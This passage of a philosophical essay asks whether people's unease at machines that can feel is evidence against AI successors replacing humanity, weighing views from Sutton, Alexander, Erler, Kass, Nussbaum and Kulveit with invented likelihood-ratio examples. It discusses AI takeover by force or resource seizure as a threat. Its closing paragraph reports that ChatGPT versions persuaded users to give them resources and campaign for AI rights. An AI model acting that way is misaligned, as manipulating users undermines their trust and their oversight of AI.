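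The first and last steps are weaker than Sutton allows. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without first agreeing on how to run the world. Intelligent beings gain power only if they seek it and others can't restrain them. Even if all four steps hold, they aren't a reason to welcome the result.

Sutton welcomes machine successors for separate reasons. He thinks the universe is passing from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as plants and people, to beings that designers understand and can change. He told Patel that people could regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He said this "feels to me like a choice", but wondered how something people feel so strongly about could be one.

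Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody should want to hand them the future. Sutton later said any change should be voluntary. But David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay Landymore discusses in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton answers that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", which may be true but doesn't address the other reasons people have to object to being killed.

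### Conditions for stepping aside

Some critics of these proposals could still accept a successor of the right kind. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines two futures. In the first, robots and cyborgs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the second, an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something close to the first, and he tries to work out what separates it from the second.

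Consciousness comes first, because erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. He would also more readily accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and he hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any AI would develop some curiosity, since even one built to make paperclips needs to understand physics. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI built for a single goal might have no use for it.

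These qualities would not be enough for Alexander. If scientists detected an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources, he would want humans to win, though the aliens would be more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He bets that even Larry Page would want the same. Page, a co-founder of Google, once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

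The example is persuasive because the successor has all the right qualities and only the method of succession is objectionable. People keep their rights to life, liberty and property even when somebody better comes along. But the example doesn't settle whether anything would be wrong if humans chose to make way.

Other opponents would object even then, unless the successors descended from humans. They compare humanity to a family. Hardly anyone would agree to have their relatives sterilised so that cleverer and kinder strangers could take their place. Yet these opponents could accept descendants who differ from us as much as we differ from our ape ancestors, if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the change. The family comparison works better as an argument about consent than about value. Preferring my family doesn't make it better than yours, but almost everyone alive belongs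 to the family that would disappear, and nobody has asked for their consent.

A successor's descent from humans may protect ordinary people less than it seems to. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Alexander doubts that mergers of humans and machines would last. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but today the human partner adds nothing.

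Samuel objects to ranking species at all, because she thinks value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to Verdon, since the universe has no preferences to satisfy. It works less well against Faggella, because a conscious successor would also be someone, and its life could have value to it.

What the machines would take over also matters. They could make the important decisions while humans went on living, or they could be the only conscious beings left. The research organisation Forethought defends a version of the first, in which morally reflective AIs decide much of the future. One possible deal would govern the nearby region of space by present-day human values and devote distant regions to producing as much value as possible. Teslo replies that even optimistic visions of this kind leave little room for human self-determination. Someone who agreed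 with her could welcome living alongside conscious machines but still refuse to be ruled by them.

The table compares the conditions with the nearest experimental evidence on what makes people uneasy.

| Condition for accepting a successor | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| It is conscious | A computer with feelings was much eerier than one without |
| It consists of distinct individuals | None |
| It continues human values and interests | Self-directed AIs that showed empathy were eerier than scripted ones |
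| It takes over peacefully | Robots that could disregard commands seemed more threatening |
| It descends from humans | People were less comfortable with a robot identical to a human, partly because it had no biological origin |

Discomfort with robots that lack a biological origin fits the demand for descent, and fear of disobedient robots fits the demand for a peaceful process. Pauketat and colleagues likewise found that autonomy made AI seem threatening more consistently than sentience did. The finding about empathy is harder to interpret, because self-directed AIs also differ from scripted ones in autonomy. The aversion conflicts most sharply with the demand for consciousness, the quality Alexander lists first and Faggella's whole argument depends on.

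### Valuing experience and recoiling from it

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler argues for requiring machine successors to be conscious. He thinks few people would choose a much longer life if they had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything they did, even if they became extraordinary pianists or chess players. He then imagines a world populated by systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture while nobody is conscious of any of it. He doubts that such a world would contain much value.

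In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose artificial heirs as a fallback if climate change or disease threatens to end humanity. They require the heirs to be "at least" sentient or rational, which would allow machines that reason but feel nothing. Some philosophers hold that knowledge, achievement and fulfilled desires are good even if nobody experiences them. In his reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, Erler accepts that unfeeling machines might have these goods, but he questions how much the goods would be worth without any experience at all.

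Unfeeling heirs might also be useful to others. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that such heirs could preserve human knowledge for extraterrestrial visitors, and the heirs might also discover how to make conscious machines. But they would then be caretakers for some later being that can feel, which largely supports Erler's point.

Classical utilitarianism ties moral standing to pleasure and pain, so a machine that feels more than a person could even matter more than one. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any human. If humans deserve priority over frogs because human pleasures and pains are richer, such a machine might deserve priority over humans.

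People who accept Erler's view and also treat eeriness as an objection to a successor therefore have a problem:

1. A successor that can't feel would have little value.
2. So a successor worth having must be able to feel.
3. Being able to feel makes a machine eerier.
4. So the quality that makes a successor worth having also counts against it.

People can consistently find something both valuable and creepy, as many do with surgery. The problem arises only if they treat eeriness as evidence that a machine would be a bad successor. Someone could also accept all four steps and conclude that no machine should succeed humanity. But if the capacity to feel makes a successor worth having, it would be odd for the same capacity to disqualify it, which is a reason to look again at what people find eerie.

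Gray and Wegner's third experiment helps explain the aversion, because a man without feelings also unnerved people. If people recoiled from feeling itself, he should have been less unnerving than a normal man. If they recoiled from the absence of something valuable, the computer should have become less eerie when it gained feelings. Expectation mismatch fits both results, because people expect men to have feelings and computers to lack them.

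The pattern could also have two separate causes, since people might find a feeling computer absurd and an unfeeling man dangerous. A single explanation for both results is simpler, but neither experiment asked people how valuable they thought the being was, so the link to value is an inference.

If the inference is right, eeriness ratings would be a very poor guide to choosing a successor. The ordinary supercomputer barely unnerved readers. A planet left to machines like it would seem reassuringly normal to them, but by Erler's argument it would have almost no value.

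The reaction might also reverse if people thought of a machine as humanity's heir. Adding a mind to a robot made less difference to its eeriness when Appel and colleagues described it as working in nursing, a job in which people expect feelings. People may expect even more feeling from humanity's successor. If so, a successor without feelings would be the eerie one, like the man who can't feel. Sutton's choice between "offspring" and "not us" would then matter more than he suggests, because it would decide which kind of being people compare the machine with. The vignette experiments can't show which comparison people would make, because no participant read about a machine that was replacing humanity.

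### Fake feelings and rival interests

Some people may have better reasons for the aversion than surprise. They might find a machine that complains of fear creepy because they think it is pretending. Someone who values real experience should dislike a convincing imitation of it, especially in a successor, since humanity might hand over the world to beings that only acted as if their lives went well.

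The Emory psychologists' account of humanlike robots is close to this reply, since they think the creepiness comes from realising that a face which seemed alive belongs to an object. The supercomputer evidence supports the reply less, because readers learned that the machine could feel, not that it claimed to, and they gave it high ratings for experience. The hotel guests in Sasebo also count against it, because hearing that robots have no emotions made them less uneasy. People enjoy an actor's tears but resent a con man's, so perhaps open fakery is less disturbing than suspected fakery.

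Researchers could test whether the unease comes from suspecting that a machine is faking its feelings or from believing that the feelings are real. They could tell three groups that a computer says it is afraid, then tell one group that it really is, tell another that engineers programmed it to say so, and tell the third nothing more. If suspected fakery causes the unease, the group told that the fear is real should be calmer than the group told nothing more. If belief in real feelings causes it, the group told that the fear is real should be the most uneasy.

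Alternatively, people may see a feeling machine as a rival. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, by Gray, Yam and colleagues, describes machines as "agents of replacement", noting that tractors replaced oxen, and cars and trains replaced horses. A tractor takes over work without wanting anything for itself, but a machine that gets hungry needs something that people may need too. If it can also suffer, people may owe it a share. A machine with the moral priority that Schwitzgebel describes could have a stronger claim than people to all of it.

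This reply makes the aversion directly relevant to succession, because a takeover could go badly for humans through conflict over resources. It also fits the Delta-Cray, whose only named feelings were hunger and fear. But a computer that plans and acts independently hardly unnerved anyone, even though it would be a more capable competitor than one that merely feels. The reply doesn't fit the man without feelings well either, since he may seem callous but has no more needs than anyone else.

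Even if rivalry explains the unease, it counts only against successors that compete with humans, not against feeling machines in general. Under a deal like Forethought's, in which humans kept the nearby region of space, conscious machines in distant galaxies would want little that humans could use. Any remaining unease about them would need another explanation.

### Eeriness and succession in the same people

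No published study seems to have measured both how eerie people find a machine and whether they think such machines should succeed humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. People thought humanity should prevent it but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. Extinction differs from near-extinction mainly in the loss of all future generations, so people who give that loss little extra weight may also be unmoved by Faggella's promise of a vast machine future. However, the study didn't ask about machines replacing humanity.

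Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, studied 159 people's fears and feelings about AI surpassing humans, but being surpassed is different from being replaced. Dreksler and colleagues came closer to the idea of worthiness by asking whether AI with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity than AI without it, though they weren't studying eeriness. Researchers analysed online comments about humanlike robots for both uncanny reactions and fears of a "technology takeover", but people can fear that machines will take over without judging whether they should.

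Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario would make a good experiment. Participants would read that a virus is certain to end humanity within a century, and that engineers can leave behind one of two populations of machines. Both would be peaceful and equally intelligent, but only one could feel. Participants would rate how eerie each population seemed and choose which should inherit the Earth. Half of them would choose before giving their ratings.

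If most people found the feeling machines eerier and still chose them, they would be judging worth separately from eeriness. If most chose the machines without feelings, either Erler's view would have less public support than he assumes or people would be following their unease. Asking people for their reasons would help to distinguish these explanations. Some might choose the unfeeling machines out of pity, so that no machine would suffer on an empty planet.

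A second group would need to read the same descriptions without the virus and be allowed to refuse both populations. People might gladly leave the Earth to machines that feel if the alternative were leaving it to nobody, but still refuse to give it up while humans could go on living there.

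## Whether the aversion is evidence or only threatened identity

Suppose an experiment did show that people find a machine successor eerie and would refuse to hand the Earth over to it. Their unease would be evidence against the successor only if people were more likely to feel it about an unacceptable successor than an acceptable one. A successor is unacceptable if its succession would be wrong for any reason, for instance because it would take over by force or because its existence would have no value.

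### A likelihood ratio for unease

The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(unease if unacceptable) / P(unease if acceptable)

After someone reports unease, the odds that a successor is unacceptable equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The following example uses invented numbers. Someone starts with even odds, thinking a successor equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. About an unacceptable successor, 95% of people would feel uneasy, and about an acceptable one, 90% would. If a randomly chosen person feels uneasy, the probability that the successor is unacceptable becomes

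0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Almost everyone has the reaction, but it barely changes the answer. If the two figures were 90% and 30%, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise from 50% to 75%.

A high rate of unease is therefore not enough to show that the aversion is evidence. Researchers would need to know how people react to good successors as well as bad ones, but so far they have only compared machines that seem to have minds with machines that don't.

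Asking more people helps only if they react independently. With the first pair of figures, twenty people who independently felt uneasy would raise the probability to about 75%, because (0.95 / 0.90)²⁰ is about 2.9. But if all twenty are uneasy because they assume that machines can't feel, the last nineteen add almost nothing to the first. So a large majority in a survey can be weak evidence.

A calm reaction can be more informative than an uneasy one. In the first example, 5% of people would stay calm about an unacceptable successor and 10% about an acceptable one, so seeing one person stay calm would lower the probability that the successor is unacceptable from 50% to 33%.

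### What each cause of unease would reveal

If the unease comes from expectation mismatch, it is evidence that a machine differs from the machines people know. A kind successor with feelings would surprise people about as much as a cruel one, so the ratio should be close to 1.

It could even be below 1. Suppose Erler is right that a successor worth having must be conscious, so that every acceptable successor can feel, and suppose that 60% of unacceptable ones can too. If 80% of people feel uneasy about a machine with feelings and 20% about one without, the chance of unease is 0.80 for an acceptable successor. For an unacceptable one it is

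0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

One person's unease would then lower the probability that the successor is unacceptable from 50% to 41%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that unease could count slightly in a machine's favour. Surprise does give people a reason to look at the machine more closely, since one of their beliefs about machines has turned out to be wrong.

If the unease comes from category violation, it shows that people have no settled place for such a being, but it is little evidence about the being's merits. Law and custom treat most things as either persons or property, so a machine that fits neither could be mistreated or gain power before people had agreed on rules. That is a reason to settle the rules before any handover, but it would no longer apply once they were settled.

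If a machine unsettles people by threatening human distinctiveness, they have learned that it shares something they thought was uniquely human. An acceptable successor would probably share much with humans, whereas a machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would share very little. So the better successor could threaten human distinctiveness more. The unease would then be better evidence of what people's sense of worth depends on, and what they might lose, than of whether the machine would be a good successor.

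Fear of losing control or resources is the part of the aversion most likely to be evidence against machine successors, because a machine that seizes what people need is a bad successor. People told that robots could disregard commands saw them as more threatening, so this fear at least responds to a described danger. But any successor ends up in charge, including one that humans freely chose. People could use the fear to tell good successors from bad ones only if they felt it less about a voluntary handover, and researchers have not yet tested whether they do.

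The cause that would make unease most informative poorly explains the eeriness that Gray and Wegner measured, because a computer that could plan hardly bothered their participants.

### The debunking argument

A "debunking" argument tries to undermine a belief or feeling by showing that its cause has nothing to do with the truth of the matter. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) describes someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then hears that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The reader should stop believing the book, even though its stories might happen to be true.

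A debunking argument about machine successors could run as follows:

1. People feel uneasy about machines that feel because of violated expectations, unclear categories or a threat to their identity.
2. None of these causes has any connection with whether a machine would be an acceptable successor.
3. If the cause of a feeling has no connection with whether a claim is true, the feeling is not evidence for the claim.
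4. So unease about machines that feel is not evidence that they would be unacceptable successors.

The first premise is stronger than the experiments support. Each of the three explanations fits some results well and others poorly, and the premise omits fear. A careful debunker should say only that these causes probably produce most of the unease.

The second premise fails if some further fact explains both the unease and the unacceptability. Korman illustrates this kind of reply with feeding one's children. It helps them survive, which may explain both why people evolved to think it good and why it is good. Similarly, a machine's needs might both unsettle people and bring the machine into conflict with them. Unease would then be a sign of conflict to come, even if nobody who felt it had thought about conflict. But this reply works only if people react to the machine's needs rather than to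 its feelings in general. The Delta-Cray experiment couldn't show that they do.

Another reply is that people's attitudes may help to make a succession wrong. If replacing humanity requires its consent, a refusal counts whatever caused it, just as someone can turn down a marriage proposal without having to show that anything is wrong with the other person. This is a good point about refusals, but rating a machine as eerie isn't the same as refusing to be replaced by it. People might find a machine creepy and still agree to the handover, or find it charming and refuse.

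The third premise is the most secure. If nothing connects the cause of the unease with a machine's acceptability, people will feel it equally often about good and bad successors, and the likelihood ratio will be 1. Critics of such premises reply that we sometimes have good evidence of a coincidence. In Korman's example, a teacher checks the roster and finds that all thirty students are called Sam. People might likewise happen to feel uneasy only about the bad successors, but we could discover this only by examining the successors in some other way, and then we would not need the unease as evidence.

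Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes one reason to think machines would be unacceptable successors, and gives no reason to think they would be acceptable.

A debunker also needs to avoid discrediting more beliefs than intended. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that using evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs is incompatible with using it to discredit moral beliefs more broadly. Anyone who dismisses unease at machines as a product of evolution must explain why the same argument doesn't discredit the belief that bliss is good, on which Faggella's case for a worthy successor partly rests. The numbered argument is safer because it relies on particular causes that psychologists can test.

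### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998, expanded from a 1997 magazine article), by the bioethicist Leon Kass, is the best-known defence of trusting such feelings. Kass was arguing for a ban on human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. He accepts that "revulsion is not an argument", but thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He treats widespread horror as initial evidence that something is wrong, and thinks anyone who calls it timidity or superstition must prove that it is only that.

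Kass insists that cloning repels people "not because of the strangeness or novelty of the undertaking" but because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear. Psychologists can test that claim for machine minds, and Gray and Wegner's explanation, expectation mismatch, contradicts it. If they are right, people are reacting to the strangeness of a computer that feels. Extending Kass's defence to such machines would require showing that this explanation is wrong or leaves out part of the reaction.

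Kass's objection to manufacturing children applies more naturally to machine successors. In his view, having a child means saying yes to one's own replacement by someone nobody designed, and cloning would mean that children were "made rather than begotten". Machine successors would be designed throughout, which is part of what Sutton likes about them. Someone who agrees with Kass therefore has a reason to prefer children as heirs. But an unfeeling machine is designed just as much as a feeling one, so this reason doesn't explain why feelings make a machine eerier.

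A person's feelings can be a better guide than their theories. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, discuss the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who is sure that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and sad. She leaves, thinking herself irrational, and only later understands that the programme didn't suit her. Another of their examples is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but feels too much compassion to do it.

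Neither example transfers easily to machine successors. Emily's feelings responded to her daily experience of the programme, whereas people who recoiled from the Delta-Cray had read a short description. McConnell and Kennett note that experts' reliable intuitions are specific to a domain and depend partly on slower reflection, but nobody has experience of being succeeded by a machine. Huck's wiser feeling was also compassion, which might well favour the machine if the machine feels fear.

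McConnell and Kennett also ask how anyone could tell wise repugnance from a reaction to novelty. Kass's argument seems to require that the two feel different, which McConnell and Kennett think unlikely. The scales used to measure reactions to machine minds can't separate the two reactions, because a person could give a rating of 4 for "creeped out" whether they had sensed a deep wrong or had never come across such a machine before.

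### Nussbaum and Kelly against disgust

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, argues that if Kass says disgust is always wise, he must defend many cases in which it plainly wasn't, and if he says it is sometimes wise, he needs a criterion for telling when. For machine minds, the criterion might be that a machine would take power by force. But then we could reject such machines on that ground, and the unease would only be useful as a reminder to check.

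Nussbaum thinks emotions contain judgements that people can examine like other beliefs, so she doesn't distrust emotions in general. She treats disgust as a special case because its content is the idea of contamination, and because she connects it with a wish not to be an animal. She draws on research by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that people refuse to eat cockroaches even after sterilisation has removed any danger.

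That criticism may not apply to the unease people feel about machine minds. A computer doesn't rot or produce bodily waste, and Ho and MacDorman treat eeriness as distinct from disgust. A hungry computer might still remind people of their own animal nature, since animals also feel hunger and fear. But if that reminder caused the unease, a man who couldn't feel fear or pain should be less unnerving than a normal man, and people found him more unnerving.

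A variation on the cockroach experiment would help to settle this. Researchers could offer people a wiped memory chip from a computer that had supposedly felt fear, to use in their own laptops. If people refused a chip they knew to be empty, they would be treating the feeling as a contaminant, and Nussbaum's criticism would apply. If they didn't mind using it, we would have to judge the reliability of eeriness separately from that of disgust.

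Daniel Kelly, a philosopher at Purdue University who wrote *Yuck! The Nature and Moral Significance of Disgust*, objects to disgust because of its origins. He traces it to two defences, one against poisons and one against parasites, which people later used to enforce social norms and mark the boundaries of groups. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that disgust is easily triggered because, for our ancestors, false alarms were less dangerous than missing something harmful.

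An alarm like that goes off in most cases of real danger but also in most cases without any, much like the reactions of 95% and 90% in the invented example. Kelly concludes that disgust should carry no weight in moral deliberation. If unease at machine minds also marks a group's boundary, we learn from it only that the machine is an outsider, which we already knew. Kelly also warns that disgust makes it easy to treat its targets horribly, which would be a serious danger if machines could suffer.

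Handing the world to a bad successor could be the worst mistake humanity ever made, which justifies caution even if nobody feels uneasy. Unease that arises almost as often about good successors as about bad ones adds very little to the case for caution, even though the high stakes might seem to favor a reaction that is easily set off.

"No weight" is probably too strong as a general rule. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer reports that defenders of disgust reply that every emotion produces false alarms and has a history that doesn't perfectly match its moral use, so the same objections would discredit them all. He suggests trusting disgust according to its record in a particular domain. Someone who has usually found good reasons for their disgust at the treatment of animals can trust it for a while in a new case where no reason comes to mind. If they never find one, they should stop trusting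 it in that case.

Whether aversion to machine successors counts as evidence depends on how reliable disgust has been in the domain they belong to. One possible domain is new technology, where Fischer thinks people who don't share Kass's ideals will deny that disgust has a great record. Kass himself observes that people have grown used to in vitro fertilisation. The record may be better in another possible domain, the treatment of beings that can feel. But that record comes from distress at the mistreatment of such beings, while the experiments with machines measured unease at machines having feelings at all.

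### When several causes mix

Even if novelty causes most of the unease, some of it may come from noticing a real problem. Suppose that 80% of people would feel uneasy about any machine successor because it was new. Of the other 20%, half would sense that something was wrong with an unacceptable successor, and none would feel uneasy about an acceptable one. The rates of unease would then be 90% and 80%, which from even odds gives

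0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

Now suppose that people have lived with such machines for years, and novelty unsettles only 10% of them. If half of the remaining 90% can still sense a real problem, the rates become 55% and 10%:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.10) ≈ 85%

These figures are invented. In both cases, half of the people not already unsettled by novelty can detect an unacceptable successor. The evidence becomes stronger only because fewer people feel uneasy for an irrelevant reason.

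The best reply to anyone who wants to ignore the aversion completely is that unease lasting through long familiarity would deserve more attention than the unease of someone reading about a feeling computer for the first time. Lasting unease still wouldn't be conclusive, because people might go on feeling that machines threatened human distinctiveness even after getting used to them. Researchers could test whether the unease persists among people who don't care whether humans are special, and whether it is stronger towards machines that people have independent reasons to reject.

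### Attachment to humanity

People may have a reason to keep the world for humans even if their feelings prove nothing about machines. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty to humans in a lecture. In his description of the lecture in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he rejects the view that special concern for human beings is a prejudice like racism or sexism. He thinks that view rests on "a deep misconception" and an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe.

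Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies Williams's argument to an attack by malevolent aliens, in which the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Williams also warned that hopes of improving humanity can come dangerously close to self-hatred. This warning applies to people who would welcome machine successors mainly because they think badly of humans.

People can prefer something out of attachment, without evidence that the alternative is worse. They feel that a perfect copy of an artwork lacks something the original has, and De Freitas and colleagues compare this to attitudes toward perfectly humanlike robots. A collector who wants the original needn't think the copy looks worse. Similarly, someone could want humans to inherit the future without believing that machines would manage it worse.

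A simple decision rule shows the difference. Let p be the probability that a successor is unacceptable, L the loss if it is, G the gain if it isn't, and A the weight a person gives to their attachment to humanity. They should refuse the successor if

p × L + A > (1 − p) × G

Suppose p = 0.5, L = 10 and G = 12. A person with no attachment compares 5 with 6 and accepts. If A is 2, the 5 becomes 7 and they refuse. If unease counts as evidence, it raises p. A successful debunking argument cancels that increase but doesn't change A.

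Critics doubt that attachment to a species deserves any weight. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, answers several objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how much favouring one's species resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of course notes, raises the possibility that partiality always needs a justification.

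The comparison with racism is strongest if the machines already exist and can suffer, because favouring humans could then deny them something they are owed. It is weaker before they exist, because there is nobody to be wronged by a decision not to build them. Attachment to humanity can therefore support not building successors more easily than it can support treating them badly.

People can love humanity without needing it to be the only thing that feels, just as parents can love a child without needing the child to be the cleverest in the class. Someone who loves humanity this way would resist its replacement by any machine, with or without feelings. But in Gray and Wegner's experiment, a powerful computer without feelings barely unnerved anyone, so the eeriness they measured doesn't look much like love of humanity.

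The aversion could be closer to injured pride, which is a weaker reason to reject a successor. Still, people who no longer felt special might feel that their lives had less point. That would be a real harm of living alongside such machines, even though it is no evidence that the machines are bad.

### Motives for welcoming succession

Supporters of succession have motives too. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why the belief that AI should replace humanity might spread, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, extinction is dreadful to think about, and nobody wants to be on the wrong side of history. Believing that replacement would be good relieves all of this discomfort.

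The likelihood ratio test applies here too. If AI developers would feel this pressure whether succession was good or bad, we can learn as little about its merits from their enthusiasm as from other people's unease. But Kulveit offers no measurements, so it is unclear how many enthusiasts the explanation fits. He also calls these ideologies "false and dangerous" but argues against them only in an appendix.

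One commenter on the essay objected that a very similar story could explain belief in AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to bring doom. If both sides have motives unconnected with the truth, pointing out those motives can't show which side is right. Faggella's motives don't change the flaws or merits of his argument about consciousness, and the same is true of the motives behind the objection that nobody has asked humanity for its consent.

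Several of Kulveit's counter-arguments don't depend on how anyone feels about machines. He thinks a wiser humanity might one day choose a handover, but that people today are in no position to make that choice for everyone who might live later. Even if some successor would be desirable, the ones we are likely to get might not be. And because people understand consciousness and value so poorly, replacing humanity might permanently destroy things whose worth they don't yet grasp.

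He also gives a reason to distrust the absence of unease. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made much progress in moral philosophy. A machine that is good at winning people over could keep them calm whether or not it would be an acceptable successor. Suppose that unacceptable successors were better at this, so that 40% of people stayed calm about them and only 10% stayed calm about acceptable ones. If both kinds were equally likely at the start, learning that one person was calm would raise the probability that the successor was unacceptable from 50% to 80%.
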